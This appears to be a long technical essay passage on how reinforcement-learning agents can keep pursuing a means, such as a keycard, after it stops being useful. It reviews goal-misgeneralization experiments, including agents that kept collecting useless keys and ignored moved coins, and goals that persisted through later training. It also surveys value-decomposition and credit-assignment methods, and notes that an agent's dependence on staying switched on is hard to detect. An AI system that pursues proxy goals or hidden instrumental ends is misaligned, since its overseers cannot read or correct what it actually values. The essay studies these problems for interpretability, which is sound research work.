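Psychologists have used both kinds of test on animals for decades. In outcome devaluation, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with an injection that causes nausea, and checks whether the rat still presses when pressing no longer delivers food. Sutton and Barto describe a 1982 experiment in which devaluation sharply reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but had little effect on rats that had made 500.

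In contingency degradation, the food stays attractive, but the experimenter breaks its connection with the lever, for instance by delivering food as often when the rat does nothing as when it presses the lever. Setting the parcel weight to zero corresponds to devaluation, and changing the lock corresponds roughly to contingency degradation.

Researchers usually take sensitivity to devaluation as a sign that an animal is acting with the outcome in mind. A split critic would pass a devaluation test without storing anything about what leads to what. The designer has already separated the values by reward, so multiplying the "parcel" component by zero removes all the value that comes from that reward.

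*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested both kinds of change on people. In the first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three pictures and learned which one ended in the larger reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence, with one of two changes. In some games the final pictures had swapped rewards, and in others the middle pictures had swapped places, so that each now led to the other sequence's ending. Participants then said which opening picture they preferred, having seen neither since the change.

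Both changes reversed which opening picture was better. People adjusted their preferences more after a change in the rewards than after a change in the connections (p < 0.01), and they took longer to answer after a change in the connections. But in both cases they adjusted far more than in games where nothing had changed.

According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers had traditionally treated both changes as tests of model-based learning. A model-based learner should handle both equally well, whereas a plain temporal-difference learner should fail at both because it never gets to revisit the opening picture.

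Momennejad and colleagues therefore looked at a method in between, the successor representation. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future, counting later visits for less. *Reward Bases* derives it by rearranging the definition of value:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr

Here r lists the reward in each state, T holds the probabilities of moving between states, I is the identity matrix, and M is the stored table of expected visits. If a reward changes, the agent updates r and multiplies it by M again, but if a connection between states changes, M is out of date and the agent has to relearn it from experience.

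| Learner | Reward changes | Means-end link changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic | Adjusts over further runs | Adjusts over further runs |
| Split critic | Adjusts at once if the designer changes a weight | Adjusts over further runs |
| Successor representation | Adjusts at once | Adjusts over further runs |
| Planner with a model of the environment | Adjusts at once | Adjusts as soon as it learns of the change |

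The split critic's advantage is narrower than the successor representation's. In the experiment, two final pictures swapped rewards. A split critic could handle the swap only if each final picture had its own reward term. If both rewards shared a single "money" term, there would be no separate weights to change.

A simpler explanation for the results is that people plan in both cases but learn about connections more slowly than about rewards. Momennejad and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which participants moved through the rooms of a castle to collect rewards. They recruited 115 people and excluded 27 who had not learned the task. One condition added a large new reward that made a different choice best in a middle room. Participants had to learn only about a reward, but the best choice at the start now depended on a different onward route.

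People found this as hard as a changed connection. Significantly more of them switched to the correct first choice after an ordinary change in reward than after either of the other changes, which did not differ significantly from each other. This is evidence that slow learning of connections is not the whole explanation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a later study, still includes, among the alternatives it simulates, a planner that learns rewards faster than connections.

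A mixture of planning and the successor representation fitted both experiments best. The mixture may partly reflect what people do between decisions. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* investigates how people piece together separate memories while they are not acting. Doing so could update stored values before the next choice. After the door failed, a robot could similarly replay its trip from the corridor to the card cell, which would lower the corridor's value without another trip.

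Momennejad and colleagues also cite evidence that damage to rats' prefrontal cortex impairs learning about contingencies but not about how desirable an outcome is. So in animals too, success on one test does not guarantee success on the other. The experiments show that stored values can persist, at least briefly, after the facts that justified them have changed, and that this is more likely when the link changes than when the reward does. But a person who is slow to notice a changed connection in a short game has not come to value the opening picture for its own sake.

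### Agents that kept collecting keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a well-known example of a trained agent pursuing a means after it stops being useful. The agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward and earned it nothing extra.

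Occasionally, the agent even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It could already use those keys to open chests. The agent seems to have learned to head for anything that looked like a key, whether or not reaching it was useful.

Nothing in training would have discouraged this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares the true goal in such mazes with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent pursuing the proxy would collect keys a little too early but still open chests, so the two goals are hard to tell apart. With 10 keys and 3 chests, they can usually be told apart because an agent pursuing the proxy would take long detours for keys.

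The agents in the original experiment did not learn in the test mazes, so they were like the robot with the frozen critic. The result doesn't show how long the habit would have lasted if training had continued and included useless detours.

The researchers also examined a critic directly in a different game, CoinRun, where the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

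They then compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle, and the coin made no significant difference. Splitting this critic by reward term would have changed nothing, because the reward has only one term. The single component would have been named "coin", but its value would have depended on the agent's position and hardly at all on the coin. The wall was a landmark, not a means of getting the coin, but an engineer who trusted the name would have made the same kind of mistake as with the card.

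The actor had learned something different from the critic. The researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. Someone who read the critic correctly would therefore still have predicted the agent's behavior wrongly.

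### Goals that survive a second round of training

Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that further training on a new task often doesn't clear out what an agent no longer needs. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. An agent earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 on each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on one object each for 3 million steps. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object for another 3 million steps, bringing the total to 108 agents.

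For the tests, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that had never been a training goal.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In a larger set of agents, the researchers used three-quarters of the pairs of objects to give each object a chess-style Elo score. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

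The first goal still influenced these choices after the second round of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The two-stage agents as a whole showed the same pattern.

Brown and Young explain it with a model in which every colour and shape has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its weights. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level by changing the weights of its features. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the fixed level is 2 and all weights start at 0.

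1. Training on a red diamond raises both "red" and "diamond" to 1.
2. A red cross is now worth 1 before any training on it, because it is red.
3. Training on the red cross adds the missing 1, split equally between its features. "Red" ends at 1.5 and "cross" at 0.5.
4. "Diamond" stays at 1, because the second round contained no diamonds and so never gave the agent a reason to change that weight.

Training on the red cross alone would have brought "cross" to 1. So the old goal has kept its value and also taken some of the value the new feature would otherwise have gained, and the agents showed both effects.

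The full model also allows training on one feature to affect others. It correctly predicted the favoured object in 87.7 per cent of the clear cases, against 77.3 per cent for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that included both stages but ignored their order reached 87.1 per cent. So including an agent's earlier training improves predictions of its choices a good deal, but including the order of the stages adds little.

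Whether the keycard robot keeps valuing cards may depend on whether they are present in later training. In the model, training with a second, worthless object in the maze also lowers the weights of that object's features. Cards left in a building without locks should therefore lose their value as the robot learns to pass them by. If the later training building contained no cards, their old value could survive and reappear wherever the robot next saw one.

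The claim that a terminalized means would stay hidden in a split critic's components is an extrapolation from how such critics learn. Neither Brown and Young's experiments nor the key-maze experiments tested a split critic. Brown and Young also studied earlier goals, which had once been rewarded directly, rather than means. They used one learning algorithm and one type of network, with a single training run for each sequence of goals.

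### Do capable planners keep means tied to ends?

People who think about advanced AI disagree about how likely a means is to become an end. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks the distinction between means and ends is confused. In *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*, he describes strategies that begin as ways of serving earlier goals, then "become crystallized" and produce further strategies of their own. He would rather ask how an agent's goals can cooperate than label some of them as terminal. The goals might, for example, form compromise goals that keep the most important parts of each.

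The idea of a means that has become an end fits well with a critic that learns by bootstrapping. A robot that learned this way could pick up new habits that lead to the card cell even after the card had stopped working, because the cell's old value would keep raising the values of the states before it.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that people usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone, and that he rarely sees anyone lose track of a plan they made themselves. On this view, a competent planner works out what it needs from what it is trying to achieve, so it drops the trip once the trip no longer serves its goal. But Yudkowsky also describes the mind's way of keeping track of such things as "rather ad-hoc".

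The difference is easier to see if each goal is drawn as a point with an arrow to whatever goal it serves. A planner has these arrows, so when it learns about the new lock, it can delete the one from the card to the parcel and find that the card serves no other goal. The critic has only a number at each point, with no arrow to delete, so the card's number has to fall gradually through failed attempts.

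The dispute therefore depends largely on how much of an agent's behavior comes from stored values and how much from plans it makes afresh. Planning everything from scratch takes time and memory, so even a capable agent has a reason to store some of the results. The experiments by Momennejad and colleagues suggest that people use both stored values and fresh planning. The overtrained rats show that practice can shift the balance, perhaps most for the means an animal uses most often.

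How the agent acquired the means also matters. A robot that works out that it needs the card can drop its plan to fetch it when it learns about the lock. If the robot fetches the card because thousands of rewarded runs have strengthened that behavior, it may have no plan to drop. It might even work out that the card is useless and still fetch it.

The trained key collectors described above were networks that mapped the screen image directly to an action, with no built-in way to plan. Their behavior is good evidence that agents of that kind can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, but much weaker evidence about a planner that represents what keys are for. The chocolate example covers only people who already know that the link is broken, so it doesn't show what a planner would do before learning that. A planner with an out-of-date map would also fetch the card. But once it learned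 about the new lock, it could correct the mistake everywhere, whereas the critic in the corridor example would still overestimate value after 20 failed runs.

### Was a value that vanishes with its reward ever terminal?

One could object that changing the weights already shows the card was only ever a means. When the designer sets the parcel weight to zero, the card cell's value falls from 14.5 to 4.5, and when she sets both weights to zero, it falls to zero. On this view, some value should remain if the robot valued the card for its own sake.

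This test is too strict, because even the parcel fails it. The parcel is the clearest example of an end in the building, yet collecting one is worth nothing to the robot at a weight of zero. By this standard, no critic trained entirely on reward could contain any ends. The test is also too lenient about the useless card. In the building with the new lock, the card no longer leads to anything, but the frozen critic's 14.5 still drops to zero along with the weights, just as before.

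*Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page on philosophy, gives the usual definition: something has intrinsic value if it has value regardless of whether it is also useful as a means. Testing whether the card has intrinsic value therefore requires making it useless while leaving the rewards alone, because removing the rewards would instead test where its value came from.

A better version of the objection is that, even granting this, the robot is simply mistaken. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* makes instrumental value depend on an event's "real or expected future". If the robot still expects the card to open the door, on this definition it values the card as a means and is wrong about the lock. That seems a fair description of the first few failed trips, and perhaps of a frozen critic, which could not have learned otherwise.

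But the critic's estimate for the card cell would fit equally well if the robot had a mistaken belief about the lock or if it wanted cards for their own sake. The two explanations differ only in how the robot should respond to evidence. A mistaken robot should correct its belief once the door has failed to open often enough, so the longer it keeps seeking cards while it can still learn, the less plausible it is that the robot is merely mistaken.

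The objection is right that the weights give the designer some control. If the robot acts on the weighted total, she can remove the card's value without first deciding what kind of value it is, but she can't remove that value alone. Suppose the critic is frozen, the lock has changed, and the robot is ignoring the parcel hatch in the corridor because the critic assigns 13.05 to the card route and 7 to the hatch. If she sets the parcel weight to zero, the card route keeps its sample component of 4.05 and the hatch is worth nothing, so the robot still drives to the door the card no longer opens. If she also sets the sample weight to zero, both options are worth zero, and the robot has no reason to use the hatch either.

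## Would recording what the agent passes through on the way name the means?

In the corridor, the keycard robot's split critic gives 9 for parcels and 4.05 for samples, and neither number refers to the card. The engineer might therefore want a critic that also predicts which places the robot will visit, or one that divides the value at a stop along the route. Researchers have built both kinds, mostly to speed up learning or to explain an agent's choices. Either kind can give the card cell its own entry, but the engineer still has to work out what that entry implies about the card.

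### Predicting visits as well as rewards

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, is the table of expected, discounted future visits. Momennejad and colleagues used it to model people's choices. In the keycard building, rewards come when the robot enters a room, so it is simplest to count arrivals and leave out its current location.

| Robot is now in | Card cell | Storeroom | Lab |
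|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Card cell | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Storeroom | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From the corridor, the robot enters the card cell on the next step, the storeroom one step later and the lab one step after that. Multiplying each entry by the reward for entering that place gives the corridor's value:

V(corridor) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 5 = 0 + 9 + 4.05 = 13.05

The card cell is now on the list, but it contributes nothing to the total because the multiplication assigns each reward to the cell where the robot receives it, and the robot receives no reward in the card cell. Its contribution would still be zero with a different discount factor or different rewards for parcels and samples.

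The agent can learn the table by bootstrapping, with arrivals in place of rewards:

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α [ 1(s′ = x) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x) ]

Here M(s, x) is the expected discounted number of times the agent arrives at x after starting from s, and 1(s′ = x) is 1 if the agent has just entered x and 0 otherwise.

A table with an entry for every pair of states soon becomes too large to store. Successor features replace it with a shorter list of features, such as "enters the storeroom" or "uses a unit of charge", and predict the discounted total of each. If the reward on every step is a weighted sum of the features, the value is the same weighted sum of their predicted totals. A split critic is the special case in which the features are the reward terms. For the keycard robot, "enters the storeroom" and "enters the lab" are enough to calculate the reward exactly, so a designer who wanted the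 shortest list would not include a feature for the card.

General value functions can predict quantities unrelated to reward. *Offline Learning of Counterfactual Predictions for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a general value function by the quantity to add up (the cumulant), the policy to assume, and a termination function that sets how far ahead to look. An agent can learn many such predictions at once, covering different stretches of time.

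One prediction might count the steps on which the robot arrives somewhere with the card in hand. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value in the corridor would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Another might give the probability that the robot will have the card when it reaches the storeroom door, which would be 1. The engineer would get the same two numbers if the door had no lock. She could also make predictions for a policy the robot doesn't follow, such as leaving the card behind, but only if she had already thought to ask about the card.

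### Building action values from named predictions

An agent may learn all these predictions and never use them to choose an action. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, designed an agent that has to use them. It first predicts the discounted totals of several features that a person can name. A second network, the combining function C, then turns these predictions into an action value:

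Q(s, a) = C( Q_F(s, a) )

Here Q_F(s, a) is the list of predictions for action a. The agent takes the action with the highest value, so every preference depends on the named quantities. The model is called an embedded self-prediction because its predictions describe the agent's own policy.

The policy and the predictions depend on each other, which could make training unstable. The training method therefore updates the combining function and the predictions separately. It adjusts the combining function as in ordinary deep Q-learning while holding the predictions fixed, and it adjusts the predictions using the features the agent encounters. Lin and colleagues prove that a version using tables instead of networks reaches the optimal policy and makes arbitrarily accurate predictions. The proof requires that the agent hold its learning targets fixed for long enough between updates, and that the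 features be rich enough that two choices with the same predictions always have the same value.

To explain a preference, Lin and colleagues move gradually from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one, averaging how steeply the combining function responds to each prediction along the way. They multiply that average slope by the change in the prediction to get the prediction's share of the preference. They call the explanation sound because the shares add up exactly to the difference between the two action values.

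The researchers tested the model on Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, on Lunar Lander, and on a complex strategy game. The features for Lunar Lander included future changes in distance, velocity and tilt, as well as the use of each engine and a safe landing. The researchers report that agents could learn such models effectively, and that the explanations confirmed some of the agents' reasons and exposed flaws in others.

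Unlike the successor representation, this model can give the card some credit. Leaving the sample aside, suppose the keycard robot predicts card pickups and parcels.

| Choice in the corridor | Predicted card pickups | Predicted parcels | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set off now | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Wait one step first | 0.9 | 0.81 | 8.1 |

A combining function could produce these action values by multiplying either the parcel prediction by 10 or the card prediction by 9. The explanation would attribute the whole advantage of 0.9 to the parcel in the first case and to the card in the second, and both explanations would be sound. Multiplying the card prediction by 9 would fail in the card cell, where the robot expects no more pickups but still expects a parcel. But a flexible network could use the card prediction until the robot has the card and the parcel prediction afterwards.

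The network could learn to do the same in a building where the card is useless, because pickups would predict parcels equally well there. If the explanation credits the card, the engineer learns something about how the robot calculates its preferences, but not that the card opens the door.

### Rewards and events on a timeline

Another way to record the route is to predict what will happen at each future step. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) replace the single action value with a list of the next N expected rewards, plus one entry for all later rewards. They do this because a single number doesn't show which rewards the agent expects or when.

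In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the action values are close, 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The lists of discounted rewards at each step are very different: (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down. Adding up a list gives the ordinary action value, but the total does not determine the list. The researchers found that training on the total alone did not produce the right lists, so they trained each entry separately.

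For the keycard robot in the corridor, the list is (0, 9, 4.05), where the zero corresponds to the step on which the robot picks up the card. The successor representation gives the same three numbers because the robot enters one new place on each step.

Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games to predict these lists. With 25 predicted rewards, the retrained agents scored 399 in *Breakout* (up from 386.9), 1,444 in *Space Invaders* (up from 1,324) and 2,756 in *Ms. Pac-Man* (up from 2,433). Training was about 10 per cent slower.

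The researchers also used saliency maps to see which parts of the screen affected predictions at different numbers of steps ahead. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the prediction for the next step depended mainly on the ball, while the prediction for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks. These maps are closer to what the engineer wants because they connect a future reward to particular objects. But they only measure what affects the network's prediction, which can include objects that the game doesn't require.

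*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* adds named events to the timeline. Its test agent drives a taxi with limited fuel. The agent receives a reward of 10 for picking up a passenger, 20 for dropping the passenger off and −100 for running out of fuel. Each move uses a unit of fuel and has a 10 per cent chance of failing because of traffic. The researchers trained a near-optimal policy, then separate predictors for six events, including refuelling.

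The two states compared differed only in fuel level. With 10 units, the predictors gave a high probability of a pickup after 4 or 5 steps and a drop-off after 9 or 10, with no need to refuel unless traffic caused an early delay. With 9 units, they gave a high probability of refuelling between steps 4 and 12, with the pickup and drop-off only after step 18. The predictions were accurate on average, with a mean squared error below 0.001 for every event, but the largest error in a refuelling probability was about 0.2.

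Here a means appears under its own name, at the time the taxi will use it. The same paper also shows how to turn event predictions back into value. If the events cover every possibility without overlapping, and each event always brings the same reward, then

Q(s, a) = r₁μ₁ + r₂μ₂ + … + r_Kμ_K

where r_k is the reward for event k and μ_k is the expected discounted number of times it will happen. The paper counts refuelling among the costs of a trip. In this sum, the stop that keeps the taxi running therefore makes the value lower, so it looks even worse than the keycard with its zero.

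An observer can see that fuel matters by comparing the timelines for 9 and 10 units. Either timeline alone would show only whether the taxi was likely to refuel, and a taxi that stopped at every petrol station out of habit would also be likely to refuel.

### Cutting value at a subgoal

Suppose the engineer picks a subgoal g that the robot always reaches. She can then split the value of an earlier state into the reward the robot expects before it gets there and the discounted value from there on:

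V(s) = E[discounted reward up to arrival at g] + E[γᴺ V(g)]

where N is the number of steps to g. With the card cell as the subgoal, the corridor's value splits into 0 before and 0.9 × 14.5 = 13.05 after. The successor representation credited the card cell with nothing, whereas now the whole value of the corridor comes from reaching it.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning uses cuts of this kind to make large tasks easier to learn. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich divides a task into subtasks that call one another like subroutines in a program. His main example is also a taxi, but it has no fuel tank. It drives on a grid of 25 squares, picks up a passenger at one of four marked locations and delivers the passenger to another. Each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery gives a reward of 20. The task has two subtasks, Get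 and Put, and both call a third that drives the taxi to a given location.

The value of starting a subtask has two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while it carries out subtask a. The completion function C(i, s, a) is the discounted reward it expects from then until it finishes the larger task i.

In Dietterich's worked example, the taxi is one square away from the passenger. It needs one move and one pickup to get the passenger, then seven moves and one action to deliver, so the state's value is 20 − 10 = 10. The method calculates this value as

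V(Root) = −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10

The first −1 is the move to the passenger's location. The 0 means the taxi has then arrived, and the next −1 is the pickup. The 12 is the value of everything after the pickup: 20 for the delivery minus 8 for the drive and the drop-off. Getting the passenger therefore has a value of −2, and completing the task afterwards has a value of 12. Anyone who sees these two numbers next to the name "Get" can tell that the taxi accepts a small penalty now for a larger reward later.

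This is a clearer description of a means than any split critic gives, but Dietterich divided the task and named the subtasks himself. His method relies on the programmer to identify useful subgoals and doesn't learn the hierarchy. He hoped that later researchers would automate most of this work. The hierarchy speeds up learning because a subtask can ignore whatever doesn't affect it. For instance, the taxi doesn't need to consider the passenger's destination on its way to the pickup. In three test domains, his method learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when it used such simplifications.

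### What lies beyond the end of a subtask

Dietterich's taxi learns the best way to carry out each subtask by itself, so it can miss the consequences of how a subtask ends. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, work with a three-part split that includes those consequences:

Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e

Q_r is the reward during the current choice, Q_c is the reward after it until the current subroutine ends, and Q_e, the exit value, is all the reward after that.

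In one version of the taxi task, passengers differ in generosity, and the taxi starts each new job wherever the last one ended. A learner that ignored exit values took generous passengers to remote places slightly too often, because it didn't account for having to start the next job there.

Exit values are hard to learn directly, since they can depend on almost anything that happens later. Marthi and colleagues instead learn the probability of leaving the subroutine in each possible state. They then calculate the exit value from the values the calling routine already has for those states. In a test with two passengers and 15,552 states, this did slightly better than learning the exit values directly.

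If the keycard robot had a subroutine for fetching the card, its exit value would be the number the engineer is looking for. Marthi and colleagues don't discount rewards, so the exit value would be 10 + 5 = 15. But every way of fetching the card ends in the same state, with the robot in the card cell and the card in hand, so the exit value is the same for every choice inside the subroutine and can't affect which choice is best. Marthi and colleagues point out that there is no need to calculate the exit value in such cases. The robot could fetch the card perfectly well with a critic that left it out.

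When a subroutine can end in different states, their method needs to consider only the variables that the subroutine can change and that affect later reward. This comes close to a definition of a means. Fetching the card changes whether the robot has it, and in the locked building later rewards depend on that. But to check that dependence, the engineer would need the value of leaving the subroutine without the card, which the robot never does on its usual route.

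### Showing the current subgoal beside the components

*Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* (Rietz, Magg and colleagues, 2022) combines subgoals with a split critic. The agent has to visit two locations in a square arena, one on the left and one on the right, while staying away from an obstacle on the left. Its critic has a navigation component and an obstacle component.

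The researchers first trained an agent without subgoals and placed it exactly halfway between the two locations. Its components slightly favoured moving east, and the obstacle component was very small. An observer could not tell whether the agent would visit the right-hand location first or take one step east and then turn left past the obstacle. When they changed the agent's input to show that it had already visited the right-hand location, the obstacle component became noticeably larger.

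They then trained an agent with two levels. The upper level picks a target point from an 11-by-11 grid, and the lower level, which has its own split critic, drives there. An observer can see the target alongside the critic's components. For the same step east from the same position, the obstacle component was ten times as large when the obstacle lay between the agent and its target as when the way was clear. That difference would have been hard to interpret without seeing the target.

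The current subgoal helps explain the components. Rietz and colleagues examined only a few situations in one simple environment and left a study with human users to future work. They also designed the hierarchy by hand and chose coordinates as subgoals, so the observer learns where the agent is heading but not what it needs there.

A keycard robot built this way might display "card cell" as its current target. The engineer would know where the robot was going but not why, since the upper level could choose the same target in the open building simply because the cell is on the way to the storeroom. The lower level wouldn't show the reason either. In the arena, Rietz and colleagues penalized the lower level for its distance from the current target, so reaching that target was directly rewarded whatever the upper level's reason for choosing it.

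### Passing through is not needing

All these methods describe where value goes on the robot's route, and that route is the same whether the storeroom door is locked or open. In both buildings, the robot enters the card cell once and collects all of the corridor's 13.05 afterwards, even though it needs the card only when the door is locked.

The card cell doesn't stand out from the other places on the route either. The table shows how much of the corridor's value the robot collects on entering each place, and how much it collects then or later.

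| Place | On entering | On entering or later |
|---|---|---|
| Card cell | 0 | 13.05 |
| Storeroom | 9 | 13.05 |
| Lab | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Sum | 13.05 | 30.15 |

The amounts in the middle column add up to the corridor's value, but the card cell's share is zero. In the right-hand column, the card cell and the storeroom each get the full 13.05, and the column adds up to more than twice the corridor's value. If there were a painted line across the storeroom doorway and the critic recorded each crossing, the line would get 13.05 too. The engineer therefore can't read 13.05 as the card's share of the value, or rank the places on a route by how much value passes through them.

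A means can also carry a lot of value without being needed. Suppose the locked building has the second, unlocked door between the card cell and the storeroom, and the robot uses each door half the time. Half of the 14.5 expected from the card cell then passes through the locked door. But if that door jammed permanently, the robot could always use the other one and lose no value.

The opposite error is also possible, because an agent may need something that it never passes through. If the robot starts every run with a full battery, it needs the charge at every step, but its route includes no stop at a charger and no "gets power" event. Staying switched on is even harder to spot. If nobody tries to switch the robot off, no event marks its staying on, so the designer has nothing to count and no point at which to split the value. The designer could add a prediction for "is switched on", but it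 would be high everywhere on the route and would look like a fact about the building rather than something the robot depends on.

She would also have to think of adding it. The full successor representation has a similar problem, even though it includes an entry for every state without anyone choosing them. Each state describes a complete situation, so no single entry stands for having the card. With four places, 100 battery levels, and the card either in hand or not, there are 800 states, and the robot holds the card in 400 of them. To find out how often the robot will have the card, the engineer has to add up the entries for those 400 states, which she would do only if she already suspected that the card mattered.

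Lin and colleagues defend hand-designed features, arguing that many applications already have meaningful ones or that experts can supply them at a reasonable cost, and that explanations without them may not correspond to anything people understand. This argument is good when designers know which means to look for, such as fuel, charge and access to a room, but it is less helpful when an agent has found a means nobody anticipated.

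A program could suggest subgoals, for example by listing every place that all successful runs pass through. In the keycard building, it would list the card cell, the storeroom and the lab, whether or not the door had a lock. The list would still save the engineer some work in a large building. If the robot never picks up a particular card and didn't start with it, that card isn't a means it currently uses, and she can cross it off. She would still have to find out what the robot could do without each remaining item.

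## What would separate a means that is needed from one valued for itself?

If the engineer has a simulator of each building, she can directly test what the robot could do without the card. She removes the card, starts the robot in the corridor, lets it follow its usual policy, and adds up the discounted rewards for each term. In the locked building, the components fall from (9, 4.05) to (0, 0), so the robot loses all 13.05. In the open building, they stay at (9, 4.05).

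She now knows whether the robot needs the card, but not whether it would keep pursuing a card it didn't need. After the locksmith changes the lock, the robot loses no reward if she takes the card away, yet it may still fetch one. To find out, she has to check both what the critic has stored and what the robot does.

### What does the robot lose without the card?

Suppose the locked building has an unlocked back entrance to the storeroom, reached by a route two steps longer. The robot still prefers the front door while it has the card, because the back route is worth only 0.81 × 13.05, or about 10.57. If somebody takes the card away, the loss depends on whether the robot may change its policy. If it must keep its old policy, it drives to the locked door and loses 13.05. If it may switch to the back entrance, it loses only 13.05 − 10.57 = 2.48.

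The larger number measures how much reward the robot would lose if the card went missing tonight. The smaller one, 2.48, is a better guide to how far a capable robot would go to keep its card, since giving up more reward than that would leave it worse off. The smaller number is harder to get, because the engineer has to retrain the robot without the card or have a program plan a new route. For the larger number, she only has to run the old policy.

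Removal losses can also add up to more than the value the robot started with. Suppose there is no back entrance and the robot needs both the card and a charged battery. Removing either one lowers that value by 13.05, so the two losses add up to 26.1.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides a total among its contributors without counting anything twice:

φᵢ = Σ_Z [ |Z|! (n − |Z| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(Z ∪ {i}) − v(Z) ]

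Here n is the number of candidate means, Z runs over every set of candidates that leaves out i, and v(Z) is the robot's value when it has only the things in Z. The formula adds the candidates one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what i contributes. If the card comes before the battery, it adds nothing, because the robot can't move. If it comes after the battery, it adds 13.05. The card's average is 6.525, and so is the battery's.

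*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes this as the only division that meets certain fairness conditions. The shares add up to the total, contributors with the same effect get the same share, and a contributor that never makes a difference gets nothing. The painted line across the storeroom doorway would therefore get zero, although the robot collects all 13.05 on or after crossing it.

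But the engineer can't tell from a Shapley value whether the robot can manage without something. Suppose the battery is always charged and the robot has two cards, either of which opens the door.

| | Loss if one is removed | Loss if both are removed | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and battery, both needed | 13.05 | 13.05 | 6.525 |
| Two cards, either one enough | 0 | 13.05 | 6.525 |

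The robot needs the battery and would be barely affected by losing one card, yet the two have the same Shapley value. Shapley values measure how credit is shared, so an engineer who wants to know what the robot needs should look at the removal losses, including those for pairs and larger groups.

With ten candidates, there are 1,024 combinations to test. Some researchers avoid this by removing only one contributor at a time. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes training groups of agents by comparing the joint reward with the reward the group would get without one member. This takes little compute, but if two members are interchangeable, neither would get any credit.

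### Giving credit to actions

Li and colleagues apply the Shapley value to an agent's actions instead of to objects. They take a recorded run, replace some actions with alternatives, and simulate what would have happened. The simulation reuses the recorded actions and outcomes until the altered run leaves the recorded states, then draws new ones.

Their test problem has two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action decides whether it gets a reward of 1. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides, whatever the agent does. Their method correctly gives the last action no credit when the agent wins the coin toss. They report that in small test environments, agents trained with these credits needed fewer samples to learn than agents trained with earlier methods, which never solved some of the environments.

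The credit depends on where the alternative actions come from. Li and colleagues mention random actions, a fixed reference policy, and the agent's own policy, which they use during training. Suppose picking up the card takes an action of its own, and the keycard robot always does it. In the locked building, picking up the card gets credit when compared with random actions, but none when compared with the robot's own policy, because the replacement action is the same as the original. Zero credit makes sense for training, since there is nothing left to improve, but it doesn't mean the card is useless.

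Some credit can be calculated from records alone, without a simulator. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, ask whether the agent would still have reached a reward if it had acted differently. Their method, called COCOA, measures an action's contribution to a rewarding outcome u as

w(s, a, u) = [ expected number of times u follows if the agent takes a in s ] / [ expected number of times u follows from s on average ] − 1

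where the average is over the actions that the policy might take. Suppose the robot is still exploring and picks up the card in half of its runs. In the locked building, a parcel follows every pickup and never follows otherwise. The coefficient for picking up the card is 1 / 0.5 − 1 = 1, and for leaving it there, it is 0 / 0.5 − 1 = −1. In the open building, a parcel follows either way, so both coefficients are 1 / 1 − 1 = 0.

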